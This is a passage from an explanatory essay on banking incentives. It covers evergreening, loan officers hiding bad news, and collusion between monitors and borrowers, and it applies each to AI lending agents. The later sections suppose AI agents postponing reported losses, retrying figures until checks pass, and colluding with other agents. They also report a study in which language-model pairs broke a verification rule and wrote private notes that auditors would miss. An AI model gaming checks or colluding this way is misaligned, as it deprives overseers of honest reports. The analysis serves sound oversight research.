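They then simulated an economy in which each firm borrows from one lender and compared it with an economy of many competing lenders. *Do Banks Lend to Distressed Firms?* (2023), their summary for a wider audience, reports a modest productivity loss of around 0.25%. Most of the loss came from firms growing too large, and only a little came from the survival of less productive firms. Total output did not fall in either version of the simulation, and it rose by about 2% in the version where wages could not adjust, because firms used more capital and labour.

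The simulation also suggests that evergreening is hard to detect from outside. The typical firm receiving a subsidy paid 10.0% interest, while the typical firm without one paid 7.75%. The subsidised firms were riskier, and a new lender would have charged them even more. An auditor who looked for unusually low interest rates would therefore miss many subsidised loans. To identify them, the auditor would need to know what rate a new lender would have offered the same firm, and that rate is usually unknown.

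### Keeping a loss out of the accounts

In the first example, the new loan left the bank's owners better off. Now suppose the firm's prospects are much worse. A new loan still costs the bank 5 million, but the firm has only a 10% chance of repaying the 100 million in full. If it fails, the bank recovers 25 million, because the firm will have run down its assets in the meantime. Rolling over is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 25 − 5 = 27.5 million, while liquidation is worth 40 million. The chance of full repayment would have to be above about 27% for the new loan to be worth more than liquidation.

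But liquidation also means reporting a loss of 60 million now. If the bank rolls over, the firm can keep paying interest, and the bank may be able to keep the old loan in its accounts at close to full value. This matters a great deal to a bank with little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital, so a bank with 70 million would survive a loss of 60 million but might fall below the minimum.

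If the bank had only 50 million of capital, its shareholders would have another reason to roll over the loan. Liquidation would wipe them out and cost depositors, or whoever insures their deposits, 10 million. Rolling over gives the shareholders a 10% chance of keeping 45 million. In the other 90% of cases, the bank loses 80 million and depositors lose 30 million. The shareholders' expected payoff rises from zero to 4.5 million, while depositors' expected loss rises from 10 million to 27 million. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The lender's agent acts for both shareholders and depositors, whose interests are opposed here.

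The best-known examples come from Japan after its stock and property markets collapsed in the early 1990s. Share prices fell by roughly 60% within three years, and commercial land, which often served as collateral, eventually lost about half its value. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes how the rules then rewarded banks for keeping insolvent borrowers going. A bank usually had to set aside reserves of 70% against a loan it classed as at risk, but at most 15% if it "restructured" the loan, for instance by cutting the interest rate.

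Caballero and colleagues looked for "zombies", firms that survived on subsidised credit. Banks and borrowers had little reason to disclose a subsidy, so the researchers estimated the least interest each firm could plausibly have owed if it were one of the safest borrowers in Japan, and counted it as a zombie if it paid less. By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed firms in the study met this test. They held about 15% of the total assets, so many were fairly small. The method misses some subsidies, such as a new loan at a normal rate that a firm uses to pay off an old one.

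Zombies also reduced the profits of healthier competitors by holding on to workers and continuing to sell at low prices. Caballero and colleagues estimate that, depending on the industry, healthy firms invested 4% to 36% less per year than they would have if zombies had stayed as rare as before. These figures come from extrapolating a statistical relationship, so they are less certain than the count of zombies.

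Peek and Rosengren (2003), in *Unnatural Selection*, matched lenders to borrowers among companies listed in Tokyo from 1993 to 1999. Banks were more likely to increase their lending to firms with low profits and little cash. When a firm's main bank lent it more, the firm's share price tended to do worse over the following year, so main banks do not seem to have been using inside knowledge to pick firms about to recover.

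Banks also lent more readily when their reported capital was within two percentage points of the minimum, and somewhat weaker evidence suggested that they favoured the weakest firms in particular. A bank's actual health, judged by its share price, made no significant difference. Peek and Rosengren concluded that banks wanted to appear to have enough capital, a motive they call "balance sheet cosmetics". Insurers and other non-bank lenders with no corporate ties to the borrower showed no clear tendency to favour weak firms.

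In *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)*, Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016) questioned how much of this was due to weak capital. They reanalysed the data using a better method for measuring how the effects of bank capital and firm health combine. They agreed that banks with little capital shifted more credit to weak firms, but found that banks with more capital did too. Legacy debt could explain this, since it gives even a strong bank a reason to rescue a borrower. Pressure from the Japanese government to support troubled firms could also explain it. Some of the stronger banks may also have been strong only on paper, because Japanese banks widely overstated their capital.

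**Portugal.** The Portuguese evidence makes it easier to separate cause from coincidence, because an outside event made capital scarce at some banks and not at others. In 2011 the European Banking Authority unexpectedly told a group of large banks to meet higher capital ratios by mid-2012. The effect on a Portuguese bank depended on its size and on how many government bonds it already held. *When Losses Turn into Loans* (Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo, 2023) compares the banks that fell short with other banks.

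The affected banks cut their lending overall but moved credit towards distressed firms whose losses they had been underreporting. According to an earlier version of the study (2019), Portuguese banks had to set aside more money the longer a loan was overdue, so they could delay reporting a loss by understating how late the borrower was. Once a bank had done this, it could not easily cut the borrower off, because the hidden loss would come out all at once if the firm went bankrupt.

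Several details support this explanation. Blattner and colleagues compared lending by affected and unaffected banks to the same firm, so a general rise in the firm's need for credit cannot explain the result. The shift lasted only from the announcement to the deadline. Affected banks did not increase credit to distressed firms whose losses they had already reported properly. They also underreported more losses while the pressure lasted. Gambling may also have played a part, since the government had promised to cover any remaining shortfall at the deadline.

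Blattner and colleagues calculate that the resulting misallocation of labour, capital and materials accounted for about 22% of Portugal's fall in productivity in 2012. Firms with underreported losses became less likely to close, while other firms became more likely to. The 22% figure isn't directly comparable with the much smaller one from the US simulation, because it is a share of a single bad year's decline, while the US figure is a lasting difference between two simulated economies.

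The effect of requiring banks to hold more capital depends on the timing. *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps* (Acharya, Lenzu and Wang, 2023) finds, in a theoretical model, that a tougher requirement can reduce evergreening if a bank can drop a bad borrower with little loss. If dropping the borrower means recognising a large loss, raising the requirement beyond a certain point leads to more evergreening, because the bank has less capital to spare for the loss. The paper recommends raising requirements before a crisis, whereas the Portuguese banks had to find more capital during one.

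Evergreening still happens. Asia Times (2026) quotes the research firm Rhodium as saying that banks in China tend to roll over loss-making companies' debt because of political incentives. These incentives are a separate motive from legacy debt or weak capital, but they lead to the same kind of loan.

### When the borrower is worth saving

Evergreening, like other forbearance, is sometimes the right decision. If a firm has a good business but too much debt, the bank that holds the debt may be the only lender with a reason to help. In the first example, refusing to lend would cost the bank 37 million and could put the staff out of work.

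Fukuda and Nakamura report in *Why Did "Zombie" Firms Recover in Japan?* that few of Japan's zombie firms eventually went bankrupt and that most recovered substantially in the first half of the 2000s. Lending to the ones that recovered was not necessarily a mistake.

These recoveries weaken the claim that Japanese banks were mostly wasting money on firms that could not be saved, but they do not show that the banks were right to wait. A follow-up paper, *What Happened to 'Zombie' Firms in Japan?* (Nakamura and Fukuda, 2012), found that cutting staff and fixed assets helped firms recover, while sales growth made no significant difference in the 2000s. A stricter lender might have forced the same cuts years earlier. Zombies that eventually recovered could also have driven healthier competitors out of business before they did.

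In the two examples, the bank makes the same loan to the same kind of borrower at the same cost, so someone who saw only the loan agreement could not tell the examples apart. Yet the rescue is worth 37 million more than liquidation in one and 12.5 million less in the other.

### What an AI lender would inherit

Neither motive depends on the banker being human, because the first follows from the arithmetic of legacy debt and the second from how a bank measures losses. An AI agent could acquire both from its instructions, without any wish to deceive or any contact with the borrower's agent. This is a prediction from theory and the record of human bankers, since the studies above did not test AI lenders.

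If a lender's agent had to decide what to do in the two examples, its choice would depend on what its designers had told it to maximise.

| The agent's goal | 70% chance of full repayment | 10% chance of full repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the new loan alone | Refuses | Refuses |
| Expected value of the whole loan book | Rolls over | Liquidates |
| Smallest reported loss this quarter | Rolls over | Rolls over |

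An agent that maximises the value of the loan book makes the best choice for the lender as a whole in both cases, but it still evergreens, and would do so more consistently than a banker who sometimes loses patience. Evergreening weakens the restraint that Jensen hoped debt would place on managers. His argument depends on the lender letting a firm go bankrupt if it doesn't pay, but in the evergreening range, the lender responds to a weaker firm with a cheaper loan. As with other soft budget constraints, managers who expect this may borrow more in the first place.

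The borrower's agent might also learn to exploit the lender's incentive to keep a bad borrower alive. In the model of Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, the bank has full information about the firm, so the firm cannot mislead it. In practice, the borrower's agent prepares many of the figures the lender sees. If the firm owes one lender a great deal, its agent could get cheaper credit by making the firm look closer to default than it is, as long as the firm still looks possible to save. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that the agent will make the firm look healthier than it is.

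An agent scored on reported losses is more dangerous to the lender's owners, because it rolls over loans even when the borrower has no hope of repaying. A lender could create this incentive unintentionally by rewarding its agent for keeping defaults low, or by keeping whichever version of its software reported the fewest losses last year. Both practices favour software that postpones losses. A similar problem arose in Akhtyamov's simulated compliance screen, which got worse at catching breaches when the system kept any change that reduced visible errors.

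More accurate monitoring would not fix this either. The Portuguese banks lent to the firms whose failure would have exposed hidden losses, which suggests that the banks had a fair idea of where those losses were. An agent with complete records of every loan could find such firms more quickly. But a lender could use a good forecast of defaults to keep losses out of this quarter's accounts as easily as to reduce them.

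A lender could remove the legacy-debt motive by hiding old loans from the agent that prices new ones, but that agent would behave like the one in the first row of the table and let viable firms fail. The reported-loss motive is, in principle, easier to remove without causing such failures, by scoring the agent on what the lender eventually recovers. But recovery can take years, and in the meantime someone has to estimate what the loans are worth. If the agent being scored makes those estimates, it can postpone reporting a loss by being optimistic.

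An auditor who looks only at successful rescues would also struggle to tell a value-maximising agent from one that avoids reporting losses, because both make those loans. The two behave differently only when the borrower is probably not worth saving. To judge such a case, the auditor needs the agent's estimates from before the decision: the chance of full repayment, what liquidation would have raised that day, and what the lender would recover if the rescue failed. In the second example, the auditor can use those three numbers and the 5 million cost of the new loan to calculate that the agent gave up 12.5 million of expected value to avoid reporting a loss of 60 million.

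## Loan officers who withhold bad news

A bank's owners and credit committee rarely see a borrower themselves, so they rely on a loan officer to visit the firm, read its accounts and rate its chances of repaying. That officer is also usually the original source of the estimates an auditor would need to judge a rescue. An honest estimate can help the bank's owners but hurt the officer who gives it.

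### What long contact with a borrower is worth

Relationship lending relies on long contact with a borrower and on what economists call soft information, which is hard to write down or verify. An officer who has dealt with a firm for years may know that its finance director always admits problems early, or that its stock figures are unreliable. Hard information, such as a bank balance or a missed payment, means the same thing to anyone who looks it up.

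When a recession cuts a firm's sales, a bank that knows the firm well can judge whether it will recover, and may lend when other banks would not. In ordinary years the same knowledge lets the bank charge more, because the firm cannot easily move to a rival, which would wonder why the firm's own bank was letting it go. The arrangement works like insurance, in that the firm pays extra interest in good years for support in bad ones. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, cite several studies of the 2008 financial crisis in which relationship lenders supported their borrowers more than other banks did. The evidence on price is less consistent, since some older studies they cite found that long-standing customers paid less interest.

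This kind of forbearance is part of what the firm has paid for, but to an outsider it looks much like evergreening. The officer who knows the firm is best placed to tell the two apart. That officer has usually recommended the firm's earlier loans too, so a poor rating reflects badly on the officer's own work.

### Three years with one officer

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, measured how much bad news officers held back for this reason. They used internal records from a large multinational bank's small and medium business division in Argentina, covering 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from December 1997 to December 2004. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month. Ratings from 1 (safest) to 3 were the officer's own judgement, but firms in default or foreclosure had to get a 4 or 5. A computer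 program rated each firm separately, using its accounts, payment record and collateral but not the officer's opinions.

The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. Of the relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months, so officers could anticipate a likely handover. Its timing depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing. The typical firm also borrowed from several other banks, which filed their own ratings in a public credit register. Hertzberg and colleagues could therefore test whether an officer's rating added information to the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month.

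At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a firm the officer rated 2 was about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than a firm rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. The gap had vanished by the end of the second year, but by the end of the third, with the handover close, it was 28 points. Over the first two years, officers' ratings became more favourable relative to those of other banks. In the third year, officers downgraded the firms that were more likely to default.

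Learning about the firms probably doesn't explain the pattern, because it would have improved the officers' ratings steadily. Officers who kept their firms past the deadline showed the same pattern, so the threat of a handover was enough to produce it. The computer's rating showed no such pattern. Officers had to collect fresh figures for it every month, which suggests that they stayed in touch with their firms throughout and withheld some of what they knew.

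The more honest reports also affected lending. In the last year before the usual handover date, the bank's lending followed officers' ratings more closely, and total lending rose by an estimated 41% relative to the same firms' borrowing elsewhere. Once officers had identified the weak firms, the bank could lend to the others with more confidence.

### Why officers own up before a handover

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they judged an officer's standing by how much business the bank entrusted to them. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year of a relationship went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. Downgrading a firm in the first six months did not measurably reduce an officer's business. When an officer's successor downgraded the firm, the officer lost two to five times as much business as they would have by downgrading it themselves, depending on the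 estimate. Officers seem to have understood this, because downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the handover period as in the six months after it.

The study explains this with a model in which skilled officers are better both at making sound loans and at noticing trouble. Bad news about a borrower therefore suggests that the officer who made the loan is unskilled, but noticing it suggests skill. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a skilled officer's loans turn out sound, compared with 30% of an unskilled officer's. When a loan is in trouble, a skilled officer notices 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. The bank initially thinks the officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and it expects officers to report what they find.

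If the officer reports trouble, the bank's estimate of the chance that the officer is skilled falls from 50% to

(0.3 × 0.65) ÷ (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 44%

If the officer says nothing and nobody else will ever look, the bank's estimate rises slightly, to 52%, so the officer keeps quiet. The result changes if a successor will take over and has an even chance of discovering the trouble. If the successor finds it, the bank concludes that the officer made a bad loan and then failed to notice, and its estimate falls to 19%. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate is 59%. The average estimate from hiding the news is therefore 39%, which is worse for the officer than the 44% from reporting it.

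In the full model, the borrower may also recover without help. This gives the officer a reason to wait and explains why the honest reports come only as the deadline approaches. The successor can report bad news freely because someone else made the loan.

The career data count against collusion as an explanation, because the bank gave officers less to manage after they reported bad news midway through a relationship. If officers had been hiding problems as a favour to borrowers, the bank should have taken such reports as a sign of honesty. An officer who faces this penalty has a reason to stay silent even without a deal with the borrower, who may not know that the officer is withholding anything.

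The study covers one bank with one rotation rule, so it does not establish how often banks should rotate their officers. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as the deadline approached. Rotation also means that the bank loses soft information when an officer leaves.

### When the bank cannot tell whom to blame

Rotating loan officers between branches did harm at a public-sector bank in India. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied the bank's crop loans. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so officers had to lend largely on their impressions, such as whether a farmer was honest and knew people who would help in a bad season. Every loan lasted exactly 12 months, and nothing was due until the end. Officers moved branch after about three years, so loans they made in their last year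 usually fell due under a successor.

Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected tenure were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. When one of these loans failed, the bank could not tell whether the officer who made it had chosen the borrower badly or the officer's successor had neglected to collect. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both made less effort, though their evidence about the successor is only suggestive.

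An alternative explanation is that the new officers were exposing bad loans that their predecessors had been evergreening. Bhowal and colleagues tested this with loans that an officer had expected to hand over but kept because the move came late. An officer who had been evergreening these loans could have kept hiding the losses, yet they too performed worse than loans the officer had always expected to manage to the end. Careless lending by officers who expected to leave is therefore a better explanation.

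Both rotation studies suggest that rotation makes officers more careful about whatever a successor can check and less careful about the rest. A past default is hard information that a successor can look up, and Indian officers near the end of their tenure were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before. The Argentine borrowers supplied documents and paid interest during the loan, so a new officer there could find trouble quickly.

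Covenant monitoring involves both kinds of information. Anyone can later recompute a ratio from the firm's accounts. It is much harder to check whether the managers' recovery plan was convincing enough to justify a waiver, because that judgment depends heavily on how much the monitor trusted them at the time.

### Retrying until the loan passes

If soft information lets officers hide things, a bank might try to do without it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that had done this for consumer loans. A formula rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24, using facts such as income, debts, age and payment history. The system rejected anyone who missed the cut-off. Officers could not overrule it, but they could change the figures and request a new rating.

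Loan officers had a reason to withhold bad news, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. The bank checked supporting documents for only a random sample of loans. Its official records kept only the last set of figures entered for each application, and officers were generally unaware that one risk-management database stored every attempt. That database held 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010.

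On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, and the customer needed an 11. Adding €50 to the customer's monthly income made no difference, but cutting the recorded debts to €10,000 produced an 11. The officer then tried €19,000, got another 12, went back to €10,000 and made the loan thirteen minutes after the first attempt.

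The bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 at the start of 2009. Applications with a first rating of 12 averaged 1.9 attempts before the change, when that rating passed, and 2.8 afterwards, when it failed. The average for applications with a first rating of 11, which passed under both rules, changed little.

Among loans that only just passed the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of the others. Under the old cut-off, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Some officers may have been correcting honest mistakes, but that alone should not have made loans with many attempts riskier than others with the same final rating. In the better rating classes, where officers had no need to manipulate anything, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession, and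 when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or living costs, which are easier to leave out than a salary is to invent.

Other banks have had similar trouble with volume-based pay. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a bank moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

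Requiring a second person's approval helps, sometimes a lot, though loan officers adapt to it. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that officers lending to small businesses proposed inflated ratings when a colleague had to approve them. The colleagues expected this and reversed part of the inflation. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, estimated that one bank more than halved the default rate by requiring a risk manager's approval for its riskier mortgages.

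Covenants are open to the same manipulation, because a covenant's limit is a cut-off and add-backs are adjustable. A borrower's agent could try hundreds of combinations of add-backs in seconds and send the lender only the one that passes. None of the figures need be false, so the lender's agent would find no breach. If covenants work like the consumer loans, a firm that passes on the hundredth attempt is a worse risk than one that passes on the first, but their certificates would look the same.

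### AI scoring at Italian banks

AI credit scoring could change relationship lending by giving banks another way to judge borrowers. Gambacorta and colleagues tested this in Italy in 2019 and 2020, before and after the outbreak of Covid-19. They combined loan records with a Bank of Italy survey that asked banks whether they used AI to evaluate borrowers, and since when. Nine of 124 banks used AI this way at the start of the period, and 14 of 117 did at the end. In December 2019 these banks held about 38% of the lending in the study.

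Like the US study of evergreening, the main test compared different banks' loans to the same firm at the same time. The table gives the estimated effect of a longer relationship on term loans, the type firms mostly took out during the pandemic. "Longer" means about 2.7 times as long, such as 27 quarters compared with 10.

| Effect of a longer relationship, in percentage points | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
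| Quarterly loan growth, banks without AI scoring | −0.45 | +0.91 |
| Quarterly loan growth, banks with AI scoring | +0.75 | +0.65 |
| Interest rate, banks without AI scoring | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Interest rate, banks with AI scoring | +0.09 | +0.05 |

The banks without AI followed the insurance pattern. Before the pandemic, their long-standing customers got less new credit and paid more for it than newer customers did. In 2020 those customers got more new credit, and the extra interest they paid fell by about half. At the banks with AI, the length of the relationship mattered in 2020 much as it had before the pandemic.

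By these estimates, long-standing customers of the AI banks had better terms than other banks' long-standing customers in 2019 and roughly equal terms in 2020, but their terms did not improve between the two years as those of the other customers did. This seems to have had some effect on firms as a whole. During the pandemic, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of the study's measure of relationship length raised a firm's term loans by about 5%, but by only about 2% if the firm got all its credit from an AI bank. The effects on investment and employment followed the same pattern, with weaker statistical support.

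The results are better evidence of less insurance than of more discipline, although customers of the AI banks had also paid less for their insurance beforehand. Discipline in Jensen's sense would mean that AI banks were quicker to penalise managers who wasted money. Consistent with that, AI banks responded more strongly to a firm's earnings. When earnings were €0.8 million higher, quarterly loan growth rose by 1.0 percentage point at AI banks and 0.4 points at others, and the interest rate fell by 0.35 points at AI banks and 0.13 points at others. But the study did not measure covenant breaches, waivers or waste, and it could not separate the decision to make a loan from the monitoring that follows. Most firms that needed help in 2020 had also not caused their own difficulties, so helping them would have done little to encourage bad management.

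Even that conclusion is uncertain, because AI may not have been the cause. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a published discussion of the study, Ruzzier (2025) points out that large banks are more likely to use AI and tend to rely less on relationships anyway. The study controls for general differences between banks, including size, but large banks might treat long-standing customers differently in a crisis whether or not they use AI.

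Government guarantees, which backed much of the lending in 2020, add another difficulty. Ruzzier cites evidence that firms with longer bank relationships were more likely to get them. Gambacorta and colleagues found no significant difference between AI banks and other banks in their overall use of guarantees, but the two groups may have distributed them differently among their customers. The main test also had to leave out every firm with only one bank, and those firms probably depend on their banks the most. This removed 2.4 million of about 6.5 million observations.

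Ruzzier also considers two ways AI might produce such an effect. A bank might apply the same scoring rules in good times and bad, so nobody could make an exception in a crisis. Or it might have enough current data to see which firms were in only temporary trouble, and so rely less on its relationships with them. Rigid rules should affect all firms alike, whereas better data should have the most effect on firms that generate a lot of it. The difference matters for waivers because a lender's agent that cannot make exceptions would refuse some waivers that the owners of both the borrower and the lender would want.

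If AI banks respond more strongly to reported earnings than other banks do, their borrowers gain more by overstating those earnings. By the study's estimates, the same increase in reported earnings would reduce a firm's interest rate almost three times as much at an AI bank as at other banks.

### Which motives an AI agent could share

These studies are about human officers and scoring tools, so we can only infer how they apply to a lender's agent. The motive most likely to carry over is protecting a score tied to the loan's record. If an agent is scored on reported losses, a downgrade lowers its score, much as the Argentine officers lost part of their portfolios after a downgrade.

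The problem would be worse if one agent both recommended loans and rated them afterwards. In Argentina, the computer's rating was unaffected by any interest in earlier lending decisions, and its accuracy did not vary with the rotation schedule. A lender could give the two jobs to separate agents, but Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a borrower may not cooperate with someone whose only job is to find bad news. A borrower's agent might likewise tell such a monitor only what the contract requires.

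An AI agent that scores well when applications or certificates pass has the same incentive as the European officers with volume targets, and it can retry much faster. An agent could also become as careless as the Indian officers if its score no longer included a loan after another system took it over.

The Argentine officers disclosed bad news before a handover because the bank would keep track of who had hidden problems and give those officers less to manage. An AI agent has no such career to protect unless its designers count problems discovered later against it, so the prospect of replacement alone may not make it more honest. An agent also has no friendship with the borrower's managers and no embarrassment about refusing people it has known for years.

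But the people who run the system have careers, and a manager who chose the lender's agent and vouched for it has much the same reason as the Argentine officers to keep quiet about the breaches it missed.

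## How a monitor and a borrower come to act together

The loan officers in Argentina withheld bad news for their own reasons, and their borrowers may never have known. But if a borrower knows that its lender's monitor has found a breach, it has a reason to pay the monitor to keep quiet. Economists have studied such side deals since the 1980s, and their best-known result is a simple condition for preventing them.

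### The price of silence

Jean Tirole published the standard model in 1986. In it, a principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent. In a loan, the principal is the lender's owners, the supervisor is the lender's AI agent, and the agent is the borrower's AI agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide, and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report finding nothing, and the principal cannot tell whether that report is true.

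If side payments were impossible, the principal could pay the supervisor a fixed wage, and the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. A fixed wage fails once side payments are possible, because the supervisor earns the same wage for staying silent and so gains from even a small bribe. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier version of the model, gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. Secret payments between the two make the engineer's reports worthless, so the firm would do better not to hire an engineer.

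The principal therefore has to pay at least as much for proof as the agent can offer for silence. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out the amount for a regulator that watches a firm on behalf of Congress, and the same reasoning applies to a loan. Suppose hiding a breach is worth 10 to the borrower, which is then the most it will pay. Some of a bribe's value usually disappears on the way, because the parties risk punishment or because the bribe takes a form that the monitor values less than money. If half survives, the monitor can receive at most 5. A monitor that earns a reward of 5 for reporting the breach has nothing to gain from hiding it. In general, a side deal cannot pay if

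reward for reporting ≥ borrower's gain from concealment × share of the bribe that survives

The owners pay this reward whenever the monitor reports proof, so they may prefer to reduce the borrower's gain. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should respond to the threat of collusion in this way, by giving the firm less to protect. If a reported breach cost the borrower only 4, a reward of 2 would be enough. But the borrower's managers will not worry much about a breach that costs it little. A lender that uses this method to protect its monitor from bribery therefore weakens the restraint that Jensen hoped debt would provide.

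When the owners set the reward correctly, nobody in the model pays a bribe. A lender that has never discovered a bribe may therefore still bear the cost of preventing them. Tirole argues that this cost explains why large organisations run on impersonal rules and give middle managers so little discretion. A covenant with a fixed ratio is such a rule, but the power to waive it gives the monitor back some discretion.

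### When the monitor can report anything

In work published from 1997 onwards, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort dropped the convenient assumption that proof cannot be forged. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014), in *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, explain that information in this later research can be soft, so a supervisor can report anything. The models also do not simply assume that part of every bribe disappears, but a deal can still fail because the two parties do not know everything about each other.

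Suppose that the monitor receives the full value of any bribe and earns 3 for reporting a breach. Concealment is worth either 10 or 4 to the borrower, with equal probability, and only the borrower knows which. If the monitor demands 4, the borrower always accepts. If it demands 10, the borrower accepts half the time, and otherwise the monitor reports the breach and collects 3, for an average of 6.5. The monitor therefore demands 10. A borrower that would gain only 4 refuses, and the monitor reports its breach, even though any bribe between 3 and 4 would have left both better off.

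Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort applied this approach to supervision in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*. There, the cost of making a side deal depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is, and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. The best contract matches the one from the simpler model with an assumed loss, so the condition above remains a useful summary, but the surviving share is no longer fixed.

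This could matter for AI lenders, because what makes an agent a good monitor may also help it reach a deal with the borrower. If the lender's agent in the illustration could read the borrower's internal forecasts, it would know when to ask for slightly less than 4, and the deal would no longer fail.

Mookherjee and colleagues also found that the principal is worse off if the supervisor cares about the agent's welfare, even though such a supervisor takes less from the agent, which helps the principal. An AI model trained to be agreeable might behave as if it cared about whichever party it was dealing with. If it valued the borrower's gain at a fifth of its own, and hiding the breach gained the borrower 10, it would need a reward of at least 2 to report the breach, even if nobody could bribe it.

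A borrower may also pay the monitor in advance not to look for problems. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to find something. Software can recompute a covenant ratio with almost no effort, so these advance deals should be less of a danger for routine tests than for judgments that require a long investigation.

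### What could buy an AI agent

It may be possible to bribe an AI agent even though it has no wealth of its own and no use for cash, because most of the hidden rewards that Tirole describes are not cash. Workers reward a lenient foreman by keeping the workshop calm, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Laffont and Tirole add that an industry can reward its regulator by not criticising it in public.

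A lender's AI agent usually has targets, and anything the borrower's agent does to help meet them could work as a bribe. If the lender measures how quickly its agent closes each quarterly review, the borrower's agent can offer prompt answers in return for easy questions. The people who run the lender's agent can also take ordinary bribes, for example to raise the threshold at which it alerts an analyst.

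A reward of 5 is enough in the example because the borrower pays for the bribe itself and will not spend more than 10. But a borrower could do some favours while spending almost nothing, such as giving the lender's agent a top rating if borrowers rate it after each review. The borrower's gain then doesn't limit how much the rating can be worth to the monitor, and the reward for reporting may have to be much larger.

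The lender has an advantage here too, because points in an AI agent's score cost it no money. It could offer 100 points for every reported breach instead of 5, which would be safe in Tirole's model because the supervisor cannot invent proof. When information is soft, however, a large reward encourages the monitor to report breaches that never happened. A lender can therefore safely offer large rewards for breaches that someone else can confirm from the accounts, but not for an opinion that the managers' recovery plan will fail.

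Courts won't enforce an illegal side deal, so each side has to trust the other to keep it. Tirole's main answer is that the two parties deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. Without repeated dealings, a monitor might reasonably refuse to rely on a promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a firm can solve this problem by publicly rewarding a lenient regulator. When a firm hires a former regulator, the next one can see that leniency is rewarded, whereas later regulators don't see a secret bribe. A company that always refinances with its most lenient lender legally sends a similar signal.

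AI agents also need some record of past dealings to return a favour. A lender's agent that started every quarter with no history could not return one, but it would also lack the knowledge of the borrower that makes long relationships valuable.

### Silence that pays without a bribe

A monitor may gain from silence even if the borrower offers it nothing. Suppose a lender's agent loses 2 points when it records a breach and 1 more if the borrower disputes it. It also loses another 3 points on average because enforcement may push the borrower into default this year. If the borrower would dispute the breach, the agent saves 6 points by staying silent, so it will report the breach only if the reward for doing so is more than 6 points. If the borrower could also offer favours worth 5 points, the reward would have to be more than 11.

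The borrower's agent also gains from the monitor's silence if its targets include a clean covenant record, so the two can collude tacitly. Cutting off contact between them would prevent bribes but would not remove this incentive.

One solution is to make sure the monitor gains nothing from silence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes AI overseers with no stake in the other agents' main reward. A lender's agent whose score ignored breaches, disputes and defaults could not protect its score by keeping quiet. But like Tirole's supervisor on a fixed wage, it would also gain nothing by reporting, so any favour from the borrower could persuade it to keep quiet. It would still need a reward for reporting proof of a breach.

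Language models can learn to approve each other's work without any bribe. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game designed by Shi and colleagues in which, in each of ten rounds, two AI agents complete a task and then check each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. The logs typically run to at least 3,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rules require them to reject everything. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and the work was correct 87% of the time. Accepting without the log therefore earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, compared with 1.3 for obeying the rule.

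The agents at first rejected each other's work, learned that their verdicts were usually "wrong", and began to accept it. Across ten models, pairs came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. More capable models were not reliably better at following the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks correctly, but both agents broke the rule in 82% of rounds. Of 100 agents running one model, 98 wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first broke it. An auditor who read only the messages between the agents would have missed those notes.

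The obvious remedy is to punish a monitor for accepting bad work, but Luo and colleagues show that the punishment may have to be very large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work loses an extra penalty on top. If work is correct with probability p, accepting it unchecked pays better than rejecting it unless the extra penalty is at least

(4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

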